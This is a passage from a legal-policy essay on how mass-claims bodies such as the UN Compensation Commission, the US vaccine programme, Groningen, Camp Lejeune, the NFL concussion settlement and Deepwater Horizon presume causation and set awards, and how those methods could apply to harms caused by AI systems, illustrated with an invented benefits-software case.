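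Claims for injury and death received closer attention. The UN Compensation Commission's *Recommendations Made by the Panel of Commissioners Concerning Individual Claims* (1994) describes how a separate panel decided sample cases from some groups of similar claims. Staff then checked whether the remaining claims in the group contained the same elements, and returned doubtful ones to the panel. Claimants injured outside the official dates also had to explain how the invasion had caused their injuries. The panel accepted, for example, that people injured by leftover mines after March 1991 could qualify.

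Not everyone was paid under these methods. Egypt's central bank filed about 1.24 million claims on behalf of 915,527 workers, and the commission paid only 223,817 of them. About 90% of the other category C claims succeeded.

### Iraq's limited part

Iraq had few of a defendant's usual rights. The Security Council had already reaffirmed that Iraq was liable for any direct loss from the invasion, and the council's 15 members also sat as the commission's governing council. Iraq received periodic reports about the claims in categories A, B and C and had 30 days to comment, with no extensions. The information on category A was mostly statistical. Iraq could also address the governing council and had a larger role in some of the biggest claims. When the Kuwait Oil Company claimed the cost of putting out oil-well fires, Iraq made written submissions and the panel scheduled oral proceedings.

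Iraq therefore had to pay hundreds of thousands of awards that it had little chance to contest individually. The presumption about cars could be rebutted in principle, but this was of little use because Iraq, the only party with a reason to rebut it, saw summaries instead of claims.

The category A panel argued in 1995 that deciding every claim separately would cause excessive delay and raise costs for claimants, and even more for defendants. That argument is good for category A, where the sums were fixed and Iraq's own departure data was among the best evidence. The commission also awarded only 15% of the total sought, but this is a weaker argument because most of the reductions came from the large claims, while category A claimants received 91% of what they had asked for.

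The objection is stronger against the category C valuations. Iraq could not sensibly have disputed the value of 250,000 sets of furniture one by one, but its experts might have found errors in the regression that affected all of them. A full technical hearing on the formula would have cost little compared with arguing each valuation. The same would be true of any formula that an adjudicator applied to thousands of claims against an AI company.

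### What the commission did not have to decide

The commission's methods worked largely because liability was already settled and other organisations' records of who left dated from before anyone had a reason to claim. In category A, there was also hardly any difference between being exposed to the invasion and being harmed by it, so the commission could assume that the invasion had forced a person to flee.

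The commission decided claims quickly, but the people whose claims it approved in October 1994 were still waiting for payment in June 1996 because the compensation fund had too little money. About $50 million in awards was never paid, mainly because nobody could find the claimants by a 2006 deadline.

Ukraine's claims process has useful records but lacks the other advantages. In November 2022 the UN General Assembly called for Russia to pay reparations, but it cannot compel Russia to pay. The Council of Europe set up a Register of Damage the following year, and it opened in April 2024, starting with claims for damaged and destroyed homes. People file through Diia, the Ukrainian government's online portal, which can draw on state records. The register records eligible claims but does not decide awards. In December 2025 more than 30 states and the European Union signed a convention to create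 a claims commission that would decide them, but the convention needs 25 ratifications and sufficient funding before it takes effect. Russia takes no part, and when the states signed, no source of money for the awards was guaranteed.

A register of this kind could still help after a large AI failure by collecting claims and preserving evidence while the parties argue over liability. That dispute might last longer than companies normally keep their logs.

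### Which AI harms a list could settle

The closest AI counterpart to category A is the settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors whose books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI models on books was fair use, but that this did not excuse keeping pirated copies in a permanent library. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and the judge preliminarily approved the settlement in September 2025.

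Only works on a list of about 480,000 were eligible, which puts the payment at roughly $3,000 per work before legal fees and costs. To be listed, a book had to be in one of two pirate collections that Anthropic had downloaded, have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and have a US copyright registration made in time. Authors and publishers had to find their title on the list and show that they held the rights. The registrations came from a government office and existed before the dispute, like the passenger lists from 1990.

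The settlement is a poor guide to proving that an AI system's output injured someone. The complaint was about copying, so no author had to show that a model had reproduced a book or reduced its sales. US copyright law also lets courts award damages within set limits without proof of actual loss. The list left out many books. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and many were duplicates, but others were excluded only because nobody had registered the copyright in time.

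Other AI harms could suit the same treatment. If an AI agent sent customers' money to the wrong accounts, their banks would have independent records of every payment. If a faulty version of a billing system overcharged everyone by an amount an engineer could recalculate, the invoices would show who the victims were and how much they lost. The Dutch government's €30,000 payments to wrongly accused families also resemble category A, because the government had accepted responsibility and fixed the sum. But the records in that case came largely from the authority that had done the harm.

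An adjudicator can still use a defendant's own records, but should consider whom those records favour. Iraq's departure file was convincing partly because it helped people claiming against Iraq. A provider's log that confirms a claimant's exposure deserves similar trust, but her absence from the log is weaker evidence because the provider benefits from any gaps.

Injuries from chatbot conversations are the least suitable for this kind of checking. Providers dispute liability, and a list of users shows who had the conversations but not who was harmed.

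In the invented benefits case, matching claims to records would quickly confirm all 24,000 refusals, but it wouldn't show which ones the change of version had caused. Sampling could help if the agency accepted liability and had kept both versions and the files. Suppose, with further invented figures, that 5,000 of the 8,000 refused applicants with irregular earnings were paid weekly, and that version B misread weekly payslips. If engineers re-ran a random sample of 370 of those 5,000 files through version A and it approved 96%, the adjudicator could pay all 5,000 applicants, knowing that about 200 would probably have been refused anyway.

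The other 19,000 claimants would include about 4,200 whom the change had harmed. An adjudicator who followed the UN commission's practice would not treat a low approval rate in a sample of their files as a reason to refuse them all. Engineers would have to re-run each file, or the adjudicator would need some other evidence about each person.

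## Presuming causation and allowing rebuttal

In the invented benefits case, only the agency has both versions of the software, which are needed to re-run the remaining 19,000 files. A rebuttable presumption leaves the re-running to the agency. The adjudicator presumes that the change of version caused each refusal, and the agency pays unless it shows that version A would also have refused the claimant. The UN commission presumed that the invasion had caused the loss of people's cars, but Iraq had no practical way to rebut this. Other schemes look for contrary evidence claim by claim.

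### The parts of a presumption

Such a rule must specify what a claimant has to prove first, what the adjudicator then presumes, who may rebut that presumption, what evidence counts and how strong it must be. In the benefits case, the rule might require a claimant to prove that version B assessed her and that the agency refused her. The adjudicator would then presume that version A would have approved her. She would still have to prove that the refusal caused her to lose the flat, because the presumption doesn't cover that.

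The outcome of a claim can depend on how strong the defendant's rebuttal must be. Under Rule 301 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the default in federal civil cases, the defendant only has to produce some evidence against the presumed fact, and the burden of proof stays with the claimant. If an engineer testified that version A often refused people like the claimant, the presumption could fall away, and she would lose if she had only the overall refusal rates. A stricter rule makes the defendant prove the contrary on the balance of probabilities. The engineer's testimony would then be too vague, but a replay in which version A refused her file 70 times out of 100 would probably succeed. The strictest rules require the defendant to rule out its own contribution almost entirely. Even the replay would fail under those rules, because version A approved her file 30 times.

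| Scheme | What the claimant shows | Presumed fact | What defeats the presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vaccine programme | A listed vaccine, and a listed injury that began within a set time | The vaccine caused the injury | Proof that a factor unrelated to the vaccine more likely than not caused it |
| Groningen gas field | Building damage, in a defined area, of a kind that ground movement could cause | Gas extraction caused the damage | An evident cause that excludes gas extraction |
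| US veterans' benefits | Service in a listed place and period, and a listed disease | The veteran was exposed, and service caused the disease | Affirmative evidence to the contrary |

### The vaccine injury table

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, after lawsuits had driven some manufacturers out of the market. People file claims against the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) instead of the manufacturer, and do not have to prove that anyone was negligent. Special masters, court officers who work much like judges, decide the claims. The programme's Vaccine Injury Table lists 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), an overview by the health-policy research organisation KFF.

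For each vaccine and injury, the Table sets a period in which the first symptom must appear. A severe allergic reaction must begin within four hours, and a shoulder injury within 48 hours. For encephalopathy, a kind of brain injury, the period is three days after a whooping-cough vaccine, or between five and 15 days after one for measles, mumps and rubella. The Regulatory Review's *Stress-Testing Proposals to Add Autism to the VICP* (2026) explains that a child whose seizure resulted from a stroke does not qualify.

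The time limits exclude most coincidences. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million children receive a vaccine. An illness would strike 100 of them a year without it, and the vaccine causes five more cases, all within three days of vaccination. About one child would fall ill by coincidence in those three days, so the vaccine would have caused five of the six cases. With a 30-day limit, there would be about eight coincidental cases, and the vaccine would have caused only 38% of the total. With a one-year limit, it would have caused 5%.

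HRSA, which runs the programme, says in *Data & Statistics* (2026) that once a claimant meets the Table's requirements, HHS has to prove that an unrelated factor more likely than not caused the injury. The 1986 Act does not let HHS rely on an unknown or hypothetical cause. A family that has met the requirements therefore wins even if nobody can explain the child's illness, which would not happen in an ordinary court.

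People whose injuries are not on the Table have to prove causation. In *Althen v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2005), a federal appeals court required a medical theory connecting the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing, but not support from published medical literature. A claimant in the benefits case could build a similar argument. Her theory might be that version B misread weekly payslips, the sequence might be a log showing that it recorded four times her true income, and the timing would be a refusal soon after the switch.

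By 1 August 2026 the programme had decided 26,670 petitions and found 13,310 of them, about half, eligible for compensation. Most successful petitions ended without a finding on causation. HRSA counts 11,050 compensated petitions filed between 2006 and 2024. The parties settled 6,506 of these, HHS conceded 4,010, and the court decided only 534. The number of awards is therefore a poor measure of how many injuries vaccines have caused.

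Recent claimants have succeeded more often. *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) gives a success rate of about 85% for the 1,713 petitions decided between June 2024 and November 2025. KFF reports that the rate rose from 28% in fiscal years 2006–2015 to 77% in the following decade, and suggests that additions to the Table may partly explain the rise. The most important addition was shoulder injury from vaccination, in 2017. But the earlier decade includes two years in which the programme dismissed thousands of autism claims because it found no credible evidence that vaccines were the cause. Without those two years, the earlier rate is 49%, so the additions explain less of the rise than they appear to.

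Even with the presumption, the programme is slow and expensive. A decision takes two to three years on average. In fiscal year 2025 the programme paid lawyers about 45 cents for every dollar it paid to claimants, compared with about 10 cents in 2015. The ratio rose partly because the average award fell from about $400,000 to $138,000, but the total paid to lawyers also tripled.

A separate federal scheme for Covid-19 vaccines and other emergency treatments has no injury table for most products, including those vaccines. By June 2026 it had decided 8,004 claims and found only 149 eligible, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). The missing table may be one reason, but the scheme also requires stronger evidence, holds no hearings and does not pay for lawyers. In July 2026, Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine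 injury table* reported that HHS planned to write a table for Covid-19 vaccines.

### Who controls the list

The Health Secretary can change the main Table after at least 90 days' review by an advisory commission and 180 days of public comment. The current Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has long argued that vaccines cause autism. In September 2025 one of his advisers said a team was considering how to "capture" autism cases within the programme, and in January 2026 HHS dismissed half of the advisory commission. *RFK Allies Petition to Add More Than 300 Injuries to US Vaccine* (Aboulenein and Steenhuysen, 2026) reports that an anti-vaccine group petitioned in March to add more than 300 injuries. According to *Public Health Law and Policy Experts Urge Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr* (George Washington University, 2026), legal and public-health scholars urged Kennedy to reject the petition,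 arguing that its evidence did not come close to justifying the change.

The law professor Peter Grossi, writing in The Regulatory Review, estimates that covering profound autism would cost more than $30 billion a year, plus $100 billion to $250 billion for past cases. The programme's fund holds about $4.7 billion, so a rule that covered 2% to 5% of the past cases would empty it. Grossi proposes testing any new entry against existing medical records before adopting it, to see how many children would qualify under longer time limits or a shorter list of excluded causes. An AI claims body could similarly test a draft presumption on old case files.

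### Cracked walls in Groningen

Decades of gas extraction from the Groningen field in the northern Netherlands caused earthquakes. Walls also crack there for ordinary reasons, such as settling foundations and clay that shrinks in dry summers, so homeowners could seldom prove what had caused a particular crack. Since the end of 2016, the Dutch Civil Code has presumed that gas extraction caused any physical damage to a building that, by its nature, could reasonably have come from the resulting ground movement. A public body, the Institute for Mining Damage Groningen, decides the claims, and the state then bills the gas producer, NAM.

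The institute applies the presumption only where there is at least a 1% chance that the ground vibrated faster than two millimetres a second, which is a low threshold. For a time it also included a zone extending six kilometres from the field, because the ground sinks gradually as the gas comes out. It dropped that reason after researchers advised that gradual sinking was very unlikely to have damaged houses there.

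Inside the area, the institute's experts look for an evident cause that excludes the earthquakes. It isn't enough that shrinking clay could have produced the same crack. The institute has handled well over 100,000 claims, and paying an expert to report on every crack is expensive when the repair may cost a few thousand euros. For many claims, nobody now tries to rebut the presumption. In 2021 the institute began offering many owners a fixed €5,000, later €10,000, without investigating the cause, and more recently it has let owners choose repairs worth up to €60,000 on the same basis.

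NAM and other critics object that the institute pays for damage unrelated to gas. They are almost certainly right about some houses near the edge of the area, where strong shaking was unlikely and walls crack anyway. The institute's best defence is that sorting those houses from the rest could cost more than it saved. That defence would be more convincing if NAM, which has to pay, took part in the individual decisions.

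### Exposure inferred from place and date

When American veterans fell ill after serving near open waste fires, the armed forces had no record of what each person had breathed. Under the PACT Act of 2022, the Department of Veterans Affairs presumes exposure if a veteran served in a listed country during a listed period, such as Iraq from August 1990 or Afghanistan from September 2001. If the veteran also has a listed disease, such as certain cancers, the department presumes that military service caused it. Veterans can therefore rely on a service record and a diagnosis instead of an exposure measurement and expert opinion on causation.

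The department can rebut the presumption with affirmative evidence, for example that something that happened after the veteran left the forces caused the disease. When the evidence on each side is about equal, the veteran wins. By May 2024 the department had granted more than a million claims under the Act.

Disputes then tend to be about who the presumption covers. For years the department presumed exposure to the herbicide Agent Orange only for veterans who had set foot in Vietnam or sailed on its inland waterways, which excluded sailors who had served off the coast. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the presumption also covered those who had served in Vietnam's territorial waters.

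An AI claims body could infer exposure similarly when logs do not name the version. If the agency's deployment history shows that every office used only version B from March to September, a refusal dated in May is good evidence that version B assessed the claimant. If the rollout was staged, the adjudicator would also need to know which office handled her file. The method fails if that office ran both versions at once. It also establishes only exposure, not causation. For veterans, adjudicators can presume causation from a list of diseases linked to the exposure, but there is no ready equivalent for benefit refusals.

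### Weighing the two errors

In the benefits case, presuming causation for everyone means paying about 15,000 people whom the change did not harm. Without a presumption, about 9,000 harmed people get nothing if the refusal rates are the only evidence. Whether to presume causation depends on how bad each error is.

Let *k* be the cost of leaving one harmed person unpaid, divided by the cost of paying one person whom the change did not harm. If all losses are equal, presuming causation for everyone does less damage than refusing everyone when 9,000*k* is greater than 15,000, which means when *k* is above 1.67. For a claimant whose probability of causation is *p*, the condition is:

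*k* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

At a probability of 50%, *k* has to be above 1. The balance of probabilities therefore treats the two errors as equally bad. An adjudicator might reasonably think it worse to leave a tenant without two months' income than to make a public agency overpay by the same amount. The argument is weaker if the money comes from a fixed fund, because each mistaken payment leaves less for other claimants.

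A narrower trigger or a workable rebuttal can reduce both errors at once. The third row of this table uses the earlier invented figures for people with irregular earnings. The last row assumes that the agency re-runs every file, and that its test correctly identifies 90% of the people version A would have refused but wrongly includes 5% of the people version A would have approved.

| Rule | Harmed people left unpaid | People paid although the change did not harm them |
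|---|---|---|
| No presumption | 9,000 | 0 |
| Presumption for everyone, no rebuttal | 0 | 15,000 |
| Presumption only for people with irregular earnings, no rebuttal | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Presumption for everyone, rebuttal by re-running files | 450 | 1,500 |

If nobody can re-run the files, the narrower presumption does less damage than either of the first two rules for any *k* between about 0.33 and 4.33. Someone who prefers to apply the presumption to everyone must think that leaving a harmed person unpaid is more than four times as bad as paying an unharmed one.

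Rebuttal works well here because it is cheap for the agency. If a re-run costs €20 per file and the average loss is €3,000, the agency would spend €480,000 to re-run all 24,000 refusals and avoid about €42 million in payments. A claimant who hired her own expert for €10,000 would spend more than she could recover. But if the provider has withdrawn version A and the agency never had a copy, the agency can't re-run the files and must pay for all 24,000 refusals. A deployer can therefore safely accept such a rule only if it has a contractual right to have old versions re-run.

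The agency's tests also need checking, because the agency would choose which runs to present and would gain from every file that version A refused. The adjudicator could require the same number of runs for every file and have an independent expert repeat a random sample. The 450 harmed people who lose in the last row would need a way to challenge the result, because otherwise the presumption would protect them only until the agency ran its test.

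### Proposals for no-fault AI funds

Several legal scholars want AI compensation funds modelled on the vaccine programme. *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) proposes a state-backed fund for harm from regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where firms test products under relaxed rules. Firms usually remain liable for such harm. Utah's sandbox expressly exempts the state from liability, and the European Union's rules make the provider liable but do not specify whether the state shares responsibility.

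Tran gives four arguments for a fund: the state helps create the risk, opaque systems make lawsuits hard to win, small firms cannot bear the liability, and reliable compensation would build public trust. The first is the most specific to sandboxes, because a government that relaxes a safety rule may also remove the duty an injured person would have accused the firm of breaching. The argument about small firms is more speculative. In a longer paper, *Who Foots the Bill?*, Tran concedes that existing liability rules have not demonstrably held back AI innovation. Tran also leaves open how the state and industry would divide the cost, and whether the fund would replace lawsuits or supplement them.

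In *Compensation at the Crossroads* (2019), Pearl proposed a fund to compensate people harmed by driverless cars, run by the US road-safety regulator and financed by a tax on vehicle sales. Victims who chose the fund would give up the right to sue. Manufacturers who wanted its protection would have to share data and take part in a programme to improve their designs, partly to preserve their incentive to make cars safer.

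Sie, in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, starts from the view that injury law exists to let people hold wrongdoers to account. On that view, a patient injured by medical AI has no proper lawsuit if no one breached a duty. Sie would compensate that patient through a no-fault programme instead of stretching liability to hospitals or suppliers. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would model compensation for physical injuries on workers' compensation, with scheduled benefits and no right to sue under state law for the harms covered.

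A no-fault fund removes the need to prove negligence but not the need to prove causation. In *Who Foots the Bill?* Tran says that a fund would look for harm and "its causal relationship with an AI system", so the adjudicator must still decide causation, which is what makes these claims hard. The vaccine programme's Table makes causation easier to decide, but it took decades of medical research to establish what the Table should list. Neither of Tran's 2025 papers proposes an equivalent list for AI.

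### How far the comparison with vaccines holds

A licensed vaccine stays much the same from year to year, and doctors must record the date, manufacturer and batch number of each dose covered by the programme, so researchers can compare illness in the days after a dose with illness at other times. But a provider may change an AI system several times a year, and different users may get different versions, instructions and data. HHS took about two years, from 2015 to 2017, to add shoulder injuries to the Table, and an AI provider might replace its model repeatedly in that time.

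Even vaccine schemes have trouble with new products. *Covid-19 Vaccine No Fault Compensation Schemes*, a briefing by Gyurko, Uberti and Macleod that received pharmaceutical industry funding, contrasts well-understood childhood vaccines with those developed during a pandemic. Manufacturers had made flu vaccines by the same method for decades, yet nobody foresaw the link between a 2009 swine-flu vaccine and the sleep disorder narcolepsy. A new AI system is more like a pandemic vaccine than a childhood one, and a list of injuries it is known to cause would be nearly empty when people started using it.

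Known injuries must also be distinguishable from harms that often have other causes. A severe allergic reaction an hour after an injection is rare enough to strongly suggest that the vaccine caused it, but agencies refuse benefits every day, whether or not their software is faulty. Chatbot cases are even harder because depression is common and develops gradually, and there is no established time limit for its appearance after a conversation.

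A table could still work for a specific, tested defect, such as version B's misreading of weekly payslips in the invented case. A useful entry would cover any applicant paid weekly whom the agency refused on income grounds after a system with that defect assessed her. The agency could rebut the presumption by showing that the system read her payslips correctly or that she was ineligible for another reason. If the entry described the defect and a standard test for it instead of naming version B, it would also cover a later version with the same fault.

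Pearl's fund fits the vaccine model best of those proposed, because a crash happens at a definite moment and the car can record which software was driving. Medical AI fits when a hospital logs the version used on each scan, but human radiologists also miss tumours, so the harm can still be hard to attribute to the AI. Tran (2026) notes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that insurers can most easily cover harms with identifiable victims, measurable losses and a short time for response. Most of the crashes and many of the benefit refusals would qualify.

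The vaccine programme's funding is harder to copy. A tax on each dose pays for it, and vaccinated people also protect others. Tran acknowledges that it is less clear why the public should underwrite a private technology with no comparable public good. A tax on AI companies would avoid that objection, but a flat rate would charge careful and careless providers the same. If the fund instead charged each provider for the injuries its systems caused, it would need reliable evidence of causation, even if claimants no longer had to supply it.

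## Setting awards with a claims matrix

A rebuttable presumption can decide that a claimant wins, but it doesn't set the amount of her award. Mass-claims bodies often do that with a claims matrix, a table in which a claims officer looks up the award for the claimant's category of exposure, harm and evidence. A matrix can also vary the award with the strength of the evidence of causation, so that someone with a weaker case receives less instead of nothing.

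### Choosing the cells

The axes of a claims matrix are usually exposure, severity and strength of evidence. An axis is worth including only if it should affect the size of the award and most claimants can prove where they fall on it. An officer can't grade distress from a file in ten minutes, even though it may matter more to a claimant than anything else.

Each axis then needs boundaries. The award jumps at each one, which gives claimants just below it a reason to dispute their position, so boundaries work best where few claimants fall. The award in each cell can be the average loss of the claimants in it, reduced if causation is doubtful.

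Before anyone is paid, adjudicators should decide a random sample of claims individually and compare their awards with the amounts in the matrix. The sample should exclude the claims that the designers used to set those amounts, or the matrix will look more accurate than it is. Adjudicators should also make the comparison separately for each group of claimants, because a matrix that is accurate on average can still overpay one group and underpay another.

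Coarse cells make awards inaccurate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each refused applicant in the benefits case lost €1,000 for every month without payments. Of these applicants, 60% went one or two months without payments and lost €1,500 on average, 30% went three to five months and lost €4,000 on average, and 10% went six months or more and lost €9,000 on average. The average loss across all applicants is €3,000. If every successful claimant received €3,000, those in the lowest band would get about twice their loss on average, while those in the highest would get about a third. If each band's award were set at its own average loss, every award in the lowest band would be within €500 of the claimant's actual loss.

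Dividing the matrix into finer cells takes more proof and time. Adding the exact number of months would take little work, because the agency's payment records contain it. Adding columns for debt, illness and lost homes would require documents from each claimant and an officer to read them. If that took two hours per claim, 24,000 claims would take about 30 officers a year.

Some claims will not fit any cell of the matrix, so claimants also need a way to request individual review. If they can keep the matrix award whatever the review decides, nearly all of them have a reason to request one. If they have to give up the award first, those who need money quickly will accept an award that is too low.

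### Camp Lejeune: disease and length of exposure

Between 1953 and 1987, people at Camp Lejeune, a US Marine Corps base in North Carolina, were exposed to contaminated water. A 2022 law let them claim against the government, which now offers fixed sums for nine diseases through the Elective Option. The Department of Justice's *Public Guidance on Elective Option for Camp Lejeune Justice Act Claims* (2023) sets out a six-cell matrix.

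| Disease | 30 to 364 days at the base | 1 to 5 years | More than 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: kidney, liver and bladder cancer, leukaemias, non-Hodgkin lymphoma | $150,000 | $300,000 | $450,000 |
| Tier 2: multiple myeloma, Parkinson's disease, severe kidney disease, systemic sclerosis | $100,000 | $250,000 | $400,000 |

The offer rises by $100,000 if the disease led to death, but severity otherwise makes no difference. The tiers reflect a federal health agency's judgment of how strong the evidence is that the water can cause each disease. The Department of Justice's *Camp Lejeune Justice Act Claims* explains that grading severity could require medical records, interviews and expert opinion, and that nearly all the listed diseases are cancers or other terminal or chronic illnesses. The department left out heart defects present at birth, although the evidence of causation was strong,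 because they vary too much to treat alike.

The matrix therefore grades general causation and largely ignores specific causation. A lifelong smoker with bladder cancer gets the same offer as a non-smoker who spent the same amount of time at the base. According to Fox News' *DOJ accelerates settlement offers in Camp Lejeune water contamination cases*, only three of the base's eight water systems were contaminated, but the scheme accepts people from anywhere on the base. In court, a claimant might have to prove which system supplied her water, and the judge would consider other possible causes of her illness.

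Claimants need to supply little evidence. Navy staff search government records first and ask the claimant only for what is missing. A housing record or payslip can prove residence, but a sworn statement is not enough. Someone who already receives veterans' benefits related to the base can use that decision to prove the disease and the shortest exposure band. To reach a higher band, they need records of how long they were at the base. This is a sensible way to treat weaker proof, because the claimant gets a smaller offer instead of a refusal.

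However, offers jump sharply at the boundaries between bands. One more day at the base, from 364 days to a full year, doubles a Tier 1 offer from $150,000 to $300,000. Staff also subtract absences, so a week's leave could cost a claimant $150,000. Increasing offers gradually between the bands would have avoided this without requiring any more documents.

A claimant has 60 days to accept an offer. She can ask for reconsideration if it rests on a factual mistake, but the new offer may be lower. If she declines and sues, she cannot return to the scheme. In March 2026, offers still generally ranged from $100,000 to $550,000, according to Hoodline's *Feds Greenlight 175 Million Payout Surge for Camp Lejeune Families Near Jacksonville* (2026).

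### The NFL: diagnosis, age and seasons played

Retired American football players sued the National Football League (NFL) over brain injuries. The league denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay according to a much finer matrix. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2014) gives these amounts, in thousands of dollars. ALS is a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and CTE is a brain disease that doctors confirm after death.

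| Age at diagnosis | ALS | Death with CTE | Parkinson's | Alzheimer's | Moderate dementia | Early dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,500 | 3,500 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 45–49 | 4,500 | 3,200 | 2,470 | 2,300 | 1,900 | 950 |
| 50–54 | 4,000 | 2,300 | 1,900 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 600 |
| 55–59 | 3,500 | 1,400 | 1,300 | 1,150 | 950 | 475 |
| 60–64 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 950 | 580 | 290 |
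| 65–69 | 2,500 | 980 | 760 | 620 | 380 | 190 |
| 70–74 | 1,750 | 600 | 475 | 380 | 210 | 105 |
| 75–79 | 1,000 | 160 | 145 | 130 | 80 | 40 |
| 80 or over | 300 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |

*NFL Concussion Settlement*, a notice to players from the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, explains that a player does not have to prove that football caused his illness, or even that he had a head injury in the league. Instead, the settlement reduces the award when causation is in doubt. A player with five or more seasons gets the full amount, and each half-season short of five takes off 10% of that amount, so three seasons bring 60%. A player who never completed half a qualifying season gets 2.5%. An earlier stroke or an unrelated serious brain injury cuts the award by 75%, unless the player shows by clear and convincing evidence that it did not cause the diagnosed illness.

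The administrator applies the reductions one after another. If a player with three seasons and an earlier stroke develops Alzheimer's at 62, a base award of $950,000 falls to $570,000 and then to $142,500.

The matrix probably uses age because a man who develops dementia at 44 loses more healthy years than a man who develops it at 78, and because old age is less likely to explain the younger man's illness. It uses the number of seasons in place of the number of blows to the head, which nobody recorded.

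The NFL matrix handles boundaries better than the Camp Lejeune one. For players aged 45 to 79, the listed figures are averages for each age group, and the actual award depends on the player's exact age. If a player later develops a condition with a higher award, he receives the difference, so he doesn't have to delay his claim in case he gets worse.

The way doctors placed players in the dementia columns had a serious fault. Diagnosis depended partly on test scores, which examiners could adjust for race. Dale (2022) explains in *Judge approves fix to stem race bias in NFL concussion deal* that this "race-norming" assumed Black people start from a lower level of cognitive ability, which made it harder for Black players to show a decline.

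Suppose two players of average estimated ability each score 28 on a memory test. In this invented example, the average score is 44 for white men and 40 for Black men, with a standard deviation of 10 for both. The adjusted scale sets each group's average at 50, so the white player scores 34 and the Black player 38. Under the settlement's criteria for early dementia, a memory score counted as low only below 35. With several results like this, the white player could qualify for an award and the Black player could get nothing.

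More than 60% of living retired players are Black, according to the NFL's *Judge approves fix to stem race bias in NFL concussion deal*. Two Black retired players, Najeh Davenport and Kevin Henry, sued in 2020. The judge dismissed their lawsuit but told the parties to address the problem. Bloomberg Law's *NFL Settlement of Race-Norming Claims Gets Final Approval* (2022) reports that in March 2022 she approved an agreement to remove the racial norms. Black players whose dementia claims had failed could then have their tests rescored or take new ones, which could cost the league an extra $100 million or more. By then the fund had paid over $800 million, nearly half of it for dementia, according to PBS's *Judge approves plan between NFL, players to eliminate racial bias*.

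The table of awards did not mention race, so nobody could have found the bias by reading it. Comparing Black and white players with the same unadjusted scores would have exposed the bias before the first payment. Designers of a matrix for AI claims should run the same kind of check on any score that sorts claimants into cells.

### Deepwater Horizon: revenue patterns instead of causation

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig led to an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP's settlement with affected businesses used a matrix to decide who qualified and a formula to calculate the loss. The settlement divided the region into four zones, from Zone A, the most affected, to Zone D, the least, according to a court opinion published by FindLaw.

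The Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order & Reasons* (2013) describes what a business had to show. Tourism businesses in Zone B and most businesses in Zone A needed no evidence of causation. Other businesses in Zones B and C generally had to meet one of five tests. Three concerned revenue: a fall followed by a recovery (a "V-shaped" pattern), a modified version of that pattern, or a decline alone. A business could instead prove that customers had cancelled because of the spill, or qualify through a "causation proxy". Zone D had six tests, five of them similar to these.

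The formula compared a business's profit after the spill with its profit in the same months of an earlier period. At first the claims administrator used revenue and expenses as each business had recorded them, which could create false losses. Suppose a builder paid $80,000 for materials in June and received $100,000 for the finished job in September. His books would show a large loss in June, although the job made a $20,000 profit. BP objected, and in December 2013 the court ordered the administrator to match revenue with the expenses of earning it.

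BP lost its larger argument, that the administrator must first check whether the spill had caused each loss. In October 2012 the administrator had announced that businesses meeting the tests would be paid even if their losses had another cause, and BP had confirmed that the agreement meant this before it argued otherwise.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument by two votes to one in *In re Deepwater Horizon* (2014). Judge Southwick wrote that the parties had agreed to accept proof of loss in place of proof of causation. Each business also had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that the spill had caused its loss. During the negotiations, the administrator had asked about a firm of three accountants that lost income after the spill partly because one partner was on medical leave, and BP had replied that the claim should be paid. Southwick thought separating such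 causes for each business could be overwhelming, since even highly paid consultants make mistakes about why profits fall.

Judge Clement, dissenting, imagined a Zone A firm whose three partners had all been on medical leave for months. That firm would also qualify for payment under the administrator's policy. The judge cited evidence that lawyers had encouraged uninjured businesses to claim "[i]f the numbers work", and argued that federal courts have no power to enforce payments for losses unconnected with the defendant's conduct.

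Southwick has the better argument about what BP had agreed to. BP had also benefited from fixed rules. *The Truth About the BP Settlement* (2013), a paper by Motley Rice, a law firm for claimants, quotes an explanation that the parties negotiated the rules because an earlier compensation scheme had relied too much on accounting judgments that outsiders could not follow. In *Respondent Brief from Claims Administrator*, the administrator told the Supreme Court that the programme judged causation for every claim, but only by the agreed standards. The Supreme Court declined to hear BP's appeal in December 2014.

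Clement's example still shows a weakness in the design. A rule that lets officers set aside a claim when its own documents show a complete alternative cause would exclude the firm with three absent partners, but it would not require officers to investigate the firm with one absent partner. BP kept contesting individual awards, including one of $1.59 million to a construction contractor in Naples, Florida, which was in Zone D. BP disputed causation and lost that appeal too, according to FindLaw's copy of the opinion.

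### A matrix for the benefits case

None of these programmes could test what would have happened to each claimant without the exposure. In the invented benefits case, engineers can run that test if the agency kept both versions of the software and all the files. Suppose they re-run each of the 24,000 refused cases 100 times under version A and group the claimants by how often it approves them. The results are again invented.

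| Approvals by version A in 100 runs | Claimants | Average approval rate | Harmed by the change | Not harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 7,000 | 95% | 6,650 | 350 |
| 20 to 79 | 4,000 | 45% | 1,800 | 2,200 |
| Fewer than 20 | 13,000 | about 4% | 550 | 12,450 |

The harmed claimants total 9,000, which matches the number of extra refusals estimated from the two versions' refusal rates. Paying only the top group is far better than paying everyone or refusing everyone. But it gives 350 people money for refusals that the change did not cause, and it leaves more than a quarter of the harmed people (2,350) with nothing.

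The months each claimant went without the benefit can form the second axis. Using the average losses given earlier, the matrix looks like this:

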